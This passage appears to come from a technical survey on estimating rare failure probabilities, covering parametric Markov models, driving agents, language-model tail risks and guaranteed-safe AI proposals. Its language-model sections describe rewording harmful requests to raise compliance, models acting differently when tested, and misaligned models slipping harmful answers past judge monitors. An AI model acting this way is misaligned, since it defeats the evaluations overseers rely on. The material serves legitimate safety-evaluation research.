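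If the standard fixes the threshold in advance, some of the sampled parameter values may violate it. With 20 violations among 100 values, Badings and colleagues' bound shows at 99% confidence that at least 62% of parameter values meet the standard. This bound is more conservative than necessary. With a fixed threshold, the number of violations has a binomial distribution, so a one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit is also valid and gives about 69%.

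Their main example is a delivery drone in windy weather, with 900 parameters and about 10,000 states. The drone must be able to reach its target safely with probability at least 90%. After 5,000 draws from a uniform distribution of weather conditions, they concluded with 99.99% confidence that the drone meets this requirement on at least 90.6% of days. With northward winds twice as likely as others, the figure fell to 77.0%. The drone may use a different policy each day, because its operators know the weather before it takes off.

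The approach also works for several quantities at once. In *Sampling-Based Verification of CTMCs with Uncertain Rates* (2022), Badings, Jansen and colleagues computed the probability that an epidemic has ended by each of 26 times. They drew 100 pairs of infection and recovery rates, computed a curve for each pair, and put a band around the curves. With 99% confidence, at least 79.4% of further draws give a curve that lies entirely within the band. This is lower than 95.5% because many different draws determine the band's edges. Such bounds are often cautious. For a model of a production system, the bound from 100 draws was 86% at 90% confidence, but about 96% of 1,000 further draws fell inside the region.

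Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models*, give a scenario guarantee for a curve fitted over the whole parameter range. They draw N parameter values, compute the exact probability at each, and find the polynomial that matches all of them within the smallest possible margin. If

N ≥ (2/s) · (ln(1/δ) + m),

where m is the number of coefficients plus one, then with confidence 1 − δ the polynomial stays within this margin for all but a fraction s of parameter values. With two parameters, s = 5% and 95% confidence, a constant needs 200 draws, a linear function 280 and a quadratic 400. In a model of a cloud service, one linear fit had a margin of 0.090 and one quadratic fit 0.034. If the analyst only needs a constant upper bound, the simpler formula δ^(1/N) gives the same guarantee with 59 draws instead of 200.

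A margin of 0.034 is too wide to be informative about a one-in-a-million failure, but an analyst can fit the logarithm of p instead. For the walk with u between 0.267 and 0.4, a straight line fits ln p to within 0.19, so the estimate of p is off by at most about 21%.

All these guarantees depend on the assumed distribution of the parameters. If the real weather is stormier than assumed, the drone may fail on more days than the bound allows. For a Markov chain, an engineer can obtain a distribution by counting observed transitions and applying Bayes' theorem. *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (2026) also uses observations of the whole system, with formulas that express its overall behaviour in terms of the parameters.

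### When each failure probability is itself an estimate

If a model is too large for exhaustive checking, the analyst has only an interval for the failure probability at each drawn parameter value. The 2022 epidemic paper handles intervals that are certain to contain the exact value. It obtains them by leaving out improbable states and assuming first that all the omitted states are failures, then that none are.

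Intervals from simulation can also miss the exact value, so the analyst has to allow for two kinds of error. A simple way is to divide the error probability between them. Suppose the analyst simulates the model at 100 parameter values and computes an upper limit for each, with an error probability of 0.01% per limit, or 1% in total. The scenario bound uses another 1%. Then, with 98% confidence, the probability that a new parameter value gives a failure probability above the highest of these limits is at most 4.5%. Bringing a single limit down to one in a million takes 9.2 million runs without a failure, or 921 million for all 100 values.

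Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, extended the scenario approach to such intervals. They seek a single policy that works in unfamiliar conditions, such as one drone route for all weathers. They learn the policy from flights on some days and check it with flights on others, which gives one guarantee that accounts for the limited number of both days and flights per day. An analyst can also discard the few worst days, which raises the guaranteed performance but also the bound on the probability that a new day falls short of it.

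### Average, high-probability bound and worst case

"The failure probability is at most one in 10,000" can mean three different things when the parameters are uncertain. The table shows all three for the walk, with every value of u between 0.267 and 0.4 equally likely.

| Reading | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| u fixed at its mean, 1/3 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Average over all values of u | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
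| Level that p stays below with 95% probability | 9.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Worst case in the range | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

The walk would meet a standard of one in 10,000 on average and with 95% probability, but not in the worst case. It would meet a standard of one in a million only if the analyst ignored the uncertainty about u.

The average is the easiest to simulate. The analyst draws a new u before each run, so the results are again independent and the earlier intervals apply. But the average is 16 times the failure probability at the mean of u, and values in the top tenth of u's range account for 63% of the average. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how likely the engineer considers the highest values of u.

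An average can also mislead if many plants share the same fixed but unknown u. There is then an even chance that the expected number of failures in a million runs across all the plants is below one, but at the top of the range it is 150. Someone responsible for all the plants needs to know how likely such a high number is, and the scenario approach bounds that probability. With 100 draws of u, the highest failure probability is typically about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴.

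A worst-case claim doesn't require a probability distribution over the parameters, but sampled parameter values can't prove it, because a small region of dangerous values may lie between them. In the walk, p rises with u, so the analyst only has to check the upper end of the range. Other models need a search. *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (Van de Glind, Volk and Willemse, 2026) divides the parameter space into regions that meet the requirement and regions that violate it, up to a chosen precision. The method handles models with both random delays and unresolved choices. It first converts continuous time into small steps, which takes most of the computation.

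Chi and colleagues search for the worst value with an algorithm that repeatedly divides the parameter space into smaller boxes. They can bound how far the result is from the true maximum only if the analyst knows a limit on how fast the probability can change. On 2,997 benchmark problems, this search solved fewer cases than their scenario method, but where both succeeded, it was usually faster and often found a slightly better value.

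Badings and colleagues point out that a worst-case requirement can be too strict, because a drone that flies safely in most weather may have no safe route in a rare storm. The result also depends on the range the engineer chooses. Raising the upper limit for u from 0.4 to 0.45 increases the walk's worst-case failure probability from 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.1 × 10⁻³.

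## Rare failures of vehicles, learned agents and language models

Engineers know every parameter of a neural network, but they usually can't tell from the parameters how the network will behave in an unusual situation. Statistical model checking only has to execute the network, so it still works on systems that contain one. We worked out by hand how to make the walk fail more often, but nobody can do that for a system containing a neural network. For a language model, it can also be hard to decide whether an output is a failure.

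### Driving policies and simulated robots

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) tested a simulated car and a simulated humanoid whose controllers had learned by trial and error. A finished controller rarely fails, but earlier versions from its training fail often. The researchers trained a neural network on those failures to predict the probability f(x) that the controller fails from a starting situation x. They then sampled dangerous starting situations more often and corrected for this with likelihood ratios.

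If the original model draws x with probability P(x) and the altered one with Q(x), the mean square of the weighted outcomes is

Σ P(x)² · f(x)/Q(x).

This is smallest when Q(x) is proportional to P(x) · √f(x). Uesato and colleagues found failures and estimated failure rates several orders of magnitude faster than plain simulation, in minutes to hours instead of days. Their estimate is unbiased if every failing situation keeps a positive probability. But if the finished controller fails in a situation that its predecessors handled well, the predictor causes that situation to be sampled rarely, and the estimate will usually be too low.

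In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied the cross-entropy method to a complete driving system in simulated highway traffic, which was 2 to 20 times faster than plain simulation. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments. They removed the uneventful moments, which make up most of traffic, from the training data. They then tested a real car on test tracks among simulated vehicles, which was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic.

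These estimates are unbiased only with respect to the assumed traffic model, so they can't account for a manoeuvre that the model never produces. More recent work, such as that by Delecki, Kruse and their colleagues on pedestrians and aircraft, uses more flexible altered distributions, but the gains still range from large to none.

### Language models as probabilistic models

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The simulator draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats. This is a Markov chain in which the state is the whole text so far, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Exhaustive checking is infeasible, because even a small model with a vocabulary of 50,257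 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token answers.

To define a language model's failure probability, the analyst must fix a distribution over prompts and state exactly which outputs are bad. The randomness can come from the prompt, the sampling of tokens, or both. Users send language models billions of prompts a day, so a failure with probability one in a million could happen thousands of times a day. None of the methods below gives a sound upper bound on such a probability.

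### Random prompts and a single bad token

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simplified problem in which the true probability of failure can be measured. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight prompt distributions, such as random Spanish tokens or random fragments of Python code. The model always outputs the token with the highest logit, so only the prompt is random. A failure occurs when the model outputs one particular token.

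To get reference values for the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³², or about 4.3 billion, random prompts per distribution. For most combinations of model and distribution, they then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method had about 65,000 model calls per estimate, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once under plain sampling. The reference values are uncertain for the rarest tokens, because a token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears about four times in 2³² prompts, which gives a relative standard error of almost 50%.

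Two of their four methods use importance sampling:

- The first treats every position in the prompt separately. It multiplies the probability of each token by exp(s/T), where s estimates how much that token raises the target's logit and T is a tuning constant. This is exponential tilting, and the resulting estimate is unbiased.
- The second multiplies the probability of the whole prompt by exp(logit/T), so it can also favour combinations of tokens. It draws prompts by a random walk that changes one token at a time. The estimate is only approximately unbiased, because the walk takes time to settle and the method has to estimate a normalising constant.

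The other two use activation extrapolation, which works without finding a prompt that triggers the failure. The first records the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, fits a curve based on the normal distribution, and uses the curve to estimate the probability that the gap closes. The second splits each vector of activations, the numbers from which the model computes its logits, into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,000 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method needs only about 1/√p samples if both parts contribute equally to the failure, but recombining them doesn't help if only one part matters.

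For a true probability p and an estimate q, the loss was p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. This loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The table shows the average losses. The best constant stands in for plain sampling, which would nearly always return zero.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal curve fitted to the logit gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
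| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best, and the random walk was best on the two larger models. But the errors were large. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about 4 times too low or 11 times too high. Wu and Hilton also adjusted every method's raw estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, partly because the loss is infinite for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that an analyst would not have those true probabilities in practice.

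Importance sampling misses a failure if the search finds no prompt that causes it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input for a given output. The probability of any given output is easy to estimate, though, by treating the outputs as random. Activation extrapolation can use this kind of reasoning, but its assumptions introduce errors that more samples don't remove. When Wu and Hilton gave the recombination method many more samples, its performance levelled off below that of importance sampling.

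Parulekar and Liu apply adaptive splitting to the activations instead of the prompts. They fit a distribution to the activations and move samples through it towards the target token. Even perfect splitting would give the probability under the fitted distribution, not the real one. They also replace the loss with one that stays finite for an estimate of zero and lets the analyst choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. When underestimates and overestimates were penalised about equally, splitting performed better than the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models. When underestimates were penalised heavily, the recombination method could perform better because it tends to overestimate.

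### Prompts for closed models

These methods need access to the model's internals, but the one Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* needs only prompts and answers. They draw points from a low-dimensional normal distribution and use a second, open model's representation of tokens to turn them into prompts. Subset simulation then moves the points towards prompts with more severe outcomes. They measured how often ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. On the open models they also measured repetitive answers.

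An estimate took as few as 200 model calls, but it applies to an artificial distribution of prompts. Changing the second model changes both the prompts and the probabilities. Eshra and colleagues therefore recommend using the results to compare models under the same conditions, not to predict how often a behaviour will occur in use.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* reports more precise results for less extreme probabilities. Cross-entropy importance sampling estimated error rates of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% with relative standard errors of about 1%. Plain sampling would need 10 to 100 million questions for the same precision. Error rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4 among models that were all more than 99.9% accurate.

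### One prompt, many possible answers

A model that refuses a harmful request once may comply if the user asks again. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, a judge model rated its answers harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests had at least one answer rated harmful. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

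To estimate the probability for each request, they build an unsafe version of the model. They take the difference between the model's average activations on safe and unsafe examples, and add a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes. They can also mix each token's altered probabilities with the original ones, or return to the original model after the first few tokens. A cross-entropy search chooses the settings. The estimates are unbiased and matched plain sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers.

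This comparison covers only moderately rare outputs. The reference values came from 10,000 answers per request, so the smallest one above zero was 10⁻⁴, and Angell and colleagues left out requests with a reference value of zero. They also report much smaller estimates, one as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which plain sampling couldn't check.

This token-by-token mixing offers less protection than defensive sampling, which limits the weight of a whole answer. If a tenth of each token's probability comes from the original model, each token's weight is at most 10. These limits multiply over the answer, so five altered tokens can give a weight as high as 100,000.

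The result also depends on the wording of the request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to evade the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from about one in a million to 19%.

### Changing the model's weights

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, create the altered model by further training. Their method doesn't need any examples of the failure:

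1. Draw a batch of answers from the current altered model.
2. Adjust its weights to raise a substitute score that makes failure more likely. If the failure is that an agent obtains special permissions and deletes data, the score could be the probability of a delete command.
3. Penalise departures from the original model, and strengthen the penalty if the likelihood ratios vary too much.
4. Repeat, then draw fresh answers from the final model and compute the importance sampling estimate.

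They tested it on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. For most of them, failure means that a chosen token v appears anywhere in the answer. We can estimate the true probability p of such a failure accurately from ordinary answers, because the model computes a probability for v at every step, even if it doesn't write v. The probability that v first appears at step t is the average, over ordinary answers, of the model's probability for v at that step, counting zero if v has already appeared. Adding these averages over all steps gives p. For the rarest tokens tested, these reference values had relative standard errors of about 1%.

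For tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. With 128 answers per estimate from the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability for a typical event in this range. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not from three in a million.

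The substitute score determines which failures the altered model learns to produce. If the score is low for some kind of failure, training can make that kind rarer, and the penalty can't restore it. Yang and colleagues warn that the observed likelihood ratios can then look uniform even though an important kind of failure is missing from the sample. Their tests used scores that closely matched the failures. Such scores will be harder to find for complicated behaviour.

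### Editing answers to explore the tail

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapt a method that chemists use to study rare changes in molecules in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. They apply it to a model that writes children's stories, and the failure is text that scores as very hard to read on a standard index based on word and sentence length.

The method starts with an ordinary answer, cuts it at a random point and lets the model write a new ending. If the index changes from φ to φ′, it accepts the new answer with probability

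min(1, exp(λ(φ′ − φ))).

Otherwise it keeps the old one. With a positive λ, repeated edits lead to harder texts. In the long run, the probability of each text is its original probability multiplied by exp(λφ) and divided by an unknown constant. The method uses ten values of λ in each direction and estimates all the constants together from the overlap between the samples. It then reweights the samples to recover the original distribution.

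Dorman and colleagues compared this with 4.2 million ordinary answers, using about 400 million tokens for each method. The edited samples reached probability densities orders of magnitude lower than the ordinary ones could. Many of the hardest texts were highly repetitive, yet the model assigned them high probabilities. One repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times.

The estimate approaches the true value as the chains of edits get longer, but it is biased for chains of finite length. Doubling the number of edits changed some estimates in the tail by almost 100%. The 96% intervals come from resampling the chains, so they can't account for a kind of failure that no chain reached. Yang and colleagues also tested the method on even rarer events whose probabilities they could check, and it produced no failures for probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

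### Extrapolating from a test to deployment

A developer may want to predict what will happen over far more prompts than any test can contain. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability of a bad answer separately for each test prompt, then extrapolate from the ten highest values. Let Q(n) be the level that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions

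−ln Q(n) ≈ C · n⁻ᵏ

for large n, where C and k are constants. The ten highest values determine C and k.

For example, suppose the fitted curve gives 10⁻⁶ for one prompt in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for one in 1,000. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten, Q is about 0.2% for one prompt in 10,000 and about 1.7% for one in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, using two Claude models and the corresponding models without safety training. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a baseline that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the values. The forecasts were too low 34% of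 the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

In most of these tests, a bad answer meant one fixed sentence, whose probability can be computed directly from the model. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from the model and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any prompt's probability of a bad answer would exceed one half.

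The result is an extrapolation, and the test data cannot confirm that the curve continues. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains an unusual phrase that makes the model comply every time, and all other prompts follow the curve. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing the phrase, but 100,000 prompts in deployment would contain it about ten times. Jones and colleagues also assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which is false if attackers adapt. Even if the prompts are identical, the forecast can fail if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

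### When the judge makes mistakes

Checking whether an answer contains a given token is easy, but judging whether it is harmful usually takes another language model. Suppose this judge flags a harmless answer with probability β and misses a real failure with probability α. The share of answers it flags is

r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)β.

Suppose the failure probability p is one in a million, and the judge catches every failure but wrongly flags successful runs at a rate β of one in 10,000. A million runs then produce about 101 flags, of which one is a real failure. More runs give a more precise estimate of the flag rate r, but r is about 101 times p.

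The analyst could subtract β, but a 1% error in β is as large as p. Estimating p to within 10% would require knowing β to within about 0.1%, and measuring β that precisely takes about 10 billion correctly labelled harmless answers.

Such errors could also affect the experiment with 10,000 answers per request. If β were one in 10,000, the judge would wrongly flag at least one answer for 63% of requests whose answers were all harmless. The rate seems to be lower for Olmo-3-7B, because only 17.9% of its requests had a flagged answer. If β was the same for every request, it was at most about two in 100,000. This limit is still far higher than the smallest probabilities Angell and colleagues report, so those estimates may mostly reflect the judge's mistakes.

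A person can remove false alarms by reading the flagged answers. With plain sampling, a 10% error takes about 100 million runs, and someone would have to read about 10,000 flagged answers. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs but not the number of answers to read. Even an ideal altered model for this judge would produce 100 false alarms for every real failure, because it keeps the two in their original proportion. In practice, a search for answers the judge flags may find the kinds it flags wrongly before it finds real failures.

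False alarms make an upper limit on p too high, but missed failures can make it too low. Missed failures aren't among the flagged answers, so to show with 95% confidence that their probability is at most one in a million, someone would have to read 3 million randomly chosen answers and find no missed failures. A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes, and it may not if both judges learned from similar text. Angell and colleagues also warn that a capable misaligned model could produce harmful answers that the judge doesn't recognise.

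## Whether a sampled bound counts as a safety guarantee

Some researchers want developers to provide a quantitative safety guarantee before they deploy a powerful AI system. Simulation can bound the probability of failure, with a known chance that the bound is wrong. Whether this is good enough depends on how small that chance is and on which dangers the simulation can't cover.

### World model, specification and verifier

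Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, defined a family of proposals that combine an AI system with three other components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its environment.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks the AI against the specification, assuming that the world model is correct, and produces a quantitative guarantee.

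In the formal definition, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A set with more than one distribution leaves some choices open, such as what a person will do. The specification assigns each policy in each world model a number between 0 and 1, for example the probability of avoiding harm. The verifier computes or estimates this number, and the system qualifies if the result is in a permitted range.

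Dalrymple and colleagues allow the verifier to use random numbers, so a statistical model checker fits the formal definition. But they argue that experimental tests alone are not enough. In one of their examples, a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, and they conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. The zero-failure bound gives that conclusion a confidence level of 63%. They add that it may stop being true if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars.

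### Verifier levels

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Levels 1 to 5 are kinds of testing, including automated searches for failures. The table describes levels 6 to 10.

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 6 | An estimate that converges to the right answer if the verifier runs forever |
| 7 | The same, with a search that tries the most suspicious cases first |
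| 8 | A known limit on how much remains unchecked after a finite time |
| 9 | An upper bound that the true failure probability never exceeds |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" treats level 8 as the minimum for a strong guarantee, although its definition of guaranteed-safe AI also accepts asymptotic guarantees, which hold only in the limit of unlimited computation.

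A normal interval from plain simulation belongs at level 6. The estimate converges to the failure probability p, but the interval has no guaranteed coverage at any finite number of runs. Importance sampling with a normal interval reaches level 7 because it concentrates on dangerous runs and still converges, as long as the altered model can produce every failing run.

The Clopper–Pearson interval and the zero-failure bound fit best at level 8, because they have a known chance of error after a finite number of runs. The fit is loose because level 8 refers to the share of the state space that the verifier has covered. Three million runs without a failure limit the total probability of failing runs, but they may visit only a tiny share of the model's states. An importance-sampling estimate also reaches level 8 if the analyst has proved an upper limit on the weights and uses a Hoeffding interval.

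A bound that depends on sampling cannot reach level 9, because a level 9 bound must always be correct for the given world model, and a sound confidence interval is only guaranteed to contain the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. Ray and Thakkar's tool DiSE reaches level 9 on programs where its solver settles every region of inputs, but if it has to sample even one region, the result drops to level 8.

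### How small the chance of error must be

Suppose a regulator allows deployment only after a test certifies that a system's failure probability p is at most τ. If p is above τ, the test certifies the system with probability at most δ. The regulator wants to limit the chance that a system passes the test and then fails on its first use.

If p is at most τ, this chance is at most τ, because the failure alone has a probability of at most τ. If p is above τ, the chance is at most δ, because the system passes with a probability of at most δ. So for every p,

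P(certified and then fails) ≤ max(τ, δ).

With τ at one in a million and δ at the customary 5%, this limit is 5%. To reduce it to one in a million, δ must also be 10⁻⁶. The zero-failure test then needs

n = ln(1/δ)/τ = 13.8/10⁻⁶,

or 13.8 million clean runs instead of 3 million. Reducing δ by a factor of 50,000 takes only 4.6 times as many runs.

The zero-failure test does better than this general limit because very unsafe systems hardly ever pass it. If a system fails each run with probability p, the probability that it completes n clean runs and then fails on the next is (1 − p)ⁿ · p. This is highest when p = 1/(n + 1), where it is about 1/(2.718n). For 3 million clean runs, it is at most about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, whatever the value of p. The general limit matters for errors that are as likely with a very unsafe system as with a slightly unsafe one, such as testing the wrong version of the software.

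These figures are for a single use. If a system is used a million times, the chance that it passes 3 million clean runs and then fails at least once can be as high as 10.5%. That maximum occurs at p ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which meets the standard of one failure in a million. The main problem is therefore that the standard is too loose for a system with a million uses. Reducing that maximum to one in a million takes about 370 billion clean runs.

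All these probabilities apply before the test is run. The chance that a certified system is unsafe also depends on which systems developers submit. If they submit only unsafe systems, every certified system is unsafe, however small δ is.

### Testing until a pass

The error probability δ applies to one test, but a developer can repeat the test with fresh random numbers until the system passes. If the system's failure probability p is two in a million per run, it has a 0.25% chance of passing a test that requires 3 million runs without a failure. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 92%.

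The remedy is to count every attempt and apply the Bonferroni correction. If the regulator allows 1,000 attempts and wants a total error probability of 10⁻⁶, each attempt is allowed an error probability of 10⁻⁹ and needs 20.7 million clean runs instead of 13.8 million. The correction also works if the developer changes the system between attempts. A formal proof needs no such correction, because earlier attempts don't affect its validity.

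### ARIA's changing requirements

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has a programme to develop this kind of guarantee. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, criticises the usual evaluation of language models, in which testers sample answers to a finite list of questions, because users may ask other questions or build the model into larger systems. Dalrymple would prefer a probabilistic guarantee for each of infinitely many plausible starting conditions. Sampling can bound the failure probability for one starting condition or the average over many. It can't by itself bound the probability for every starting condition, just as it can't rule out a worse policy than those sampled.

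The first version of the programme's thesis, from February 2024, limited the machine-learning work to sound bounds. The revised version also allows estimates that are only asymptotically correct, provided they use adversarial training. This corresponds to levels 7 to 9.

Dalrymple also wants the verifier to produce certificates, which are extra output that lets a simple, trusted program check the answer. The walk example has one, the function u(i) = 2ⁱ⁻²⁰ from the coupling method. A step up doubles u and a step down halves it, so its average after one step is

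1/3 · 2u(i) + 2/3 · u(i)/2 = u(i).

The expected value of u therefore never rises during a run. Since u is never negative and equals 1 at failure, the probability of failing from position 1 is at most u(1) = 2⁻¹⁹, or about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶. A checker only has to confirm the equation at each position, and the resulting bound has no δ. This bound is twice the true value, but replacing u with the exact formula for the failure probability, which satisfies the same equation, gives p.

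Such functions are hard to find for complicated systems, so Dalrymple was also exploring certificates that consist of a trace, or record, of a randomised algorithm's run. The algorithm must be provably correct, either asymptotically or with a known error and confidence level. The checker confirms that the trace is valid and that its random numbers match those from a public random beacon, a service that publishes random numbers nobody can predict or choose.

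Without the beacon, a developer could try different seeds (the numbers that determine a simulation's random choices) until one gave a favourable result. If p is two in a million, about one seed in 400 gives 3 million runs without a failure. To prevent this, the developer has to commit to the system, the requirement and the number of runs before the beacon publishes the seed. The developer must also register every attempt, because otherwise they could discard a bad result and wait for the next seed.

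A sampling trace takes much more work to check than a proof, because a full check repeats every run. If the checker repeats only 1% of the runs, it has a 1% chance of finding a single concealed failure, and one such failure invalidates a zero-failure bound.

In the new *Safeguarded AI* programme thesis from May 2026, Ammann explains that ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for modelling and verification because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on deploying powerful AI only behind verifiers had become less likely. The new thesis still includes upper bounds on the probability of harm, but it doesn't mention sampled evidence. Its certificates are proofs and functions like u, including some functions represented by neural networks. AI finds the function, which is the hard part, and a small trusted program checks it. If that program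 checked the condition only at randomly chosen states, the result would again be a sampled bound.

The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page lists eight projects, with £22 million in funding, that test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. ARIA also dropped a planned funding round for physical systems such as energy grids, where simulation would have been more useful because chance plays a larger part.

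### Errors in the world model

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI object that a proof applies only to a mathematical model, not to the real world, where the danger is. Engineers can prove that a spacecraft's software follows its design, but not that the spacecraft will land safely. The critics doubt that anybody can model the human body well enough to prove a DNA sequence harmless, or people's minds well enough to prove that a chatbot won't mislead them. They also complain that advocates point to narrow, well-understood systems to show that guarantees are feasible, but to general-purpose AI to show that they are urgent. Some also ask why a system with a real guarantee would need monitoring afterwards.

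Martinez Suñe, a formal-verification researcher now at ARIA, replied to one critic that the aim is to limit the probability of failure, not to rule failure out, and that a computed bound with a known rate of convergence also counts as a guarantee. This corresponds to level 8, so it leaves room for sampled bounds.

A world model can also be correct without being precise. If engineers know only that a pump takes between 2 and 10 minutes to start, the model can allow any time in that range, and a bound that holds for all of them also holds for the real pump. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such cautious models where they are feasible. They would also monitor the deployed system for observations that contradict the model, and switch to a simpler backup controller if any appear. They argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those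 assumptions explicit.

If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a system that is provably safe in the model stays safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. To keep the remaining risk below one in a million over 100 steps, ε can be at most about 10⁻⁸. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about 300 million real steps without a discrepancy from the model. More simulation can make δ, the probability that the sampled bound is wrong, as small as necessary, and a formal proof eliminates it, but neither reduces ε.

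The formula assumes that errors in the model are encountered by chance, but a planner may select for them. Suppose the model wrongly makes one plan in 1,000 look excellent. An inspector who checks 100 random plans has about a 10% chance of finding such a plan. A planner that compares 1,000 plans has a 63% chance of encountering at least one, and will then choose one because it looks best.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows how much damage a rare error can do in a board game. Language models wrote the game's rules as a program, and a planner used the program to choose its moves. Such a program passes the usual test if it matches the real game at every step of a sample of random games. The game was a form of chess on a 5 × 5 board, with an extra rule that the player with more pieces wins if the game reaches 100 turns. This rule decided only 2.5% of random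 games, but about half of the games between competent planners.

A program without the rule can pass the test if the rule decides none of the sampled games. The rule decides 2.5% of random games, so the chance that it decides none of 40 is 0.975⁴⁰, or 36%. To measure how the missing rule affects play, Aguilar Martín gave a planner a handwritten program without it. The program was correct for at least 98% of the states the planner visited. But against an opponent with the true rules, the planner scored 40.4%, counting draws as half a win, compared with 49.5% when both sides had the true rules.

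About 550 random games would cut the chance of missing this rule to below one in a million, but a rule a thousand times rarer would require a thousand times as many games. Aguilar Martín also constructed a game with hidden information in which a faulty program passed all 8,156 sampled checks and then lost every game. Replacing one of the test's 2,000 random games with one played by a competent planner exposed the fault.

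The zero-failure bound was valid in these tests, but it applied to random play, and the rule missing from the program decides about 20 times as many games between competent planners as between random players. A formal proof doesn't help, because a plan proven to win under the program's rules can still lose under the real ones. More sample games didn't teach the language models the missing rule, but programs written from the complete rules passed every time and played almost as well as the true rules allowed.

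### A bound over many theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, avoid relying on a single world model. They start with a list of theories about the world and a prior probability for each, and update these probabilities as observations arrive. Before each action, they look for the highest probability of harm among the theories that are still plausible:

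1. Rank the theories by their current probability.
2. Keep each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it.
3. Compute the probability of harm under each theory in this set, and reject the action if the highest result exceeds a chosen limit.

Let π be the prior probability of the true theory. If α is less than δπ, the true theory stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest result is then an upper bound on the true probability of harm. The proof resembles the one for confidence sequences. The inverse of the true theory's current probability never rises on average, so with probability at least 1 − δ it never reaches 1/δ times its starting value. The observations don't have to be independent.

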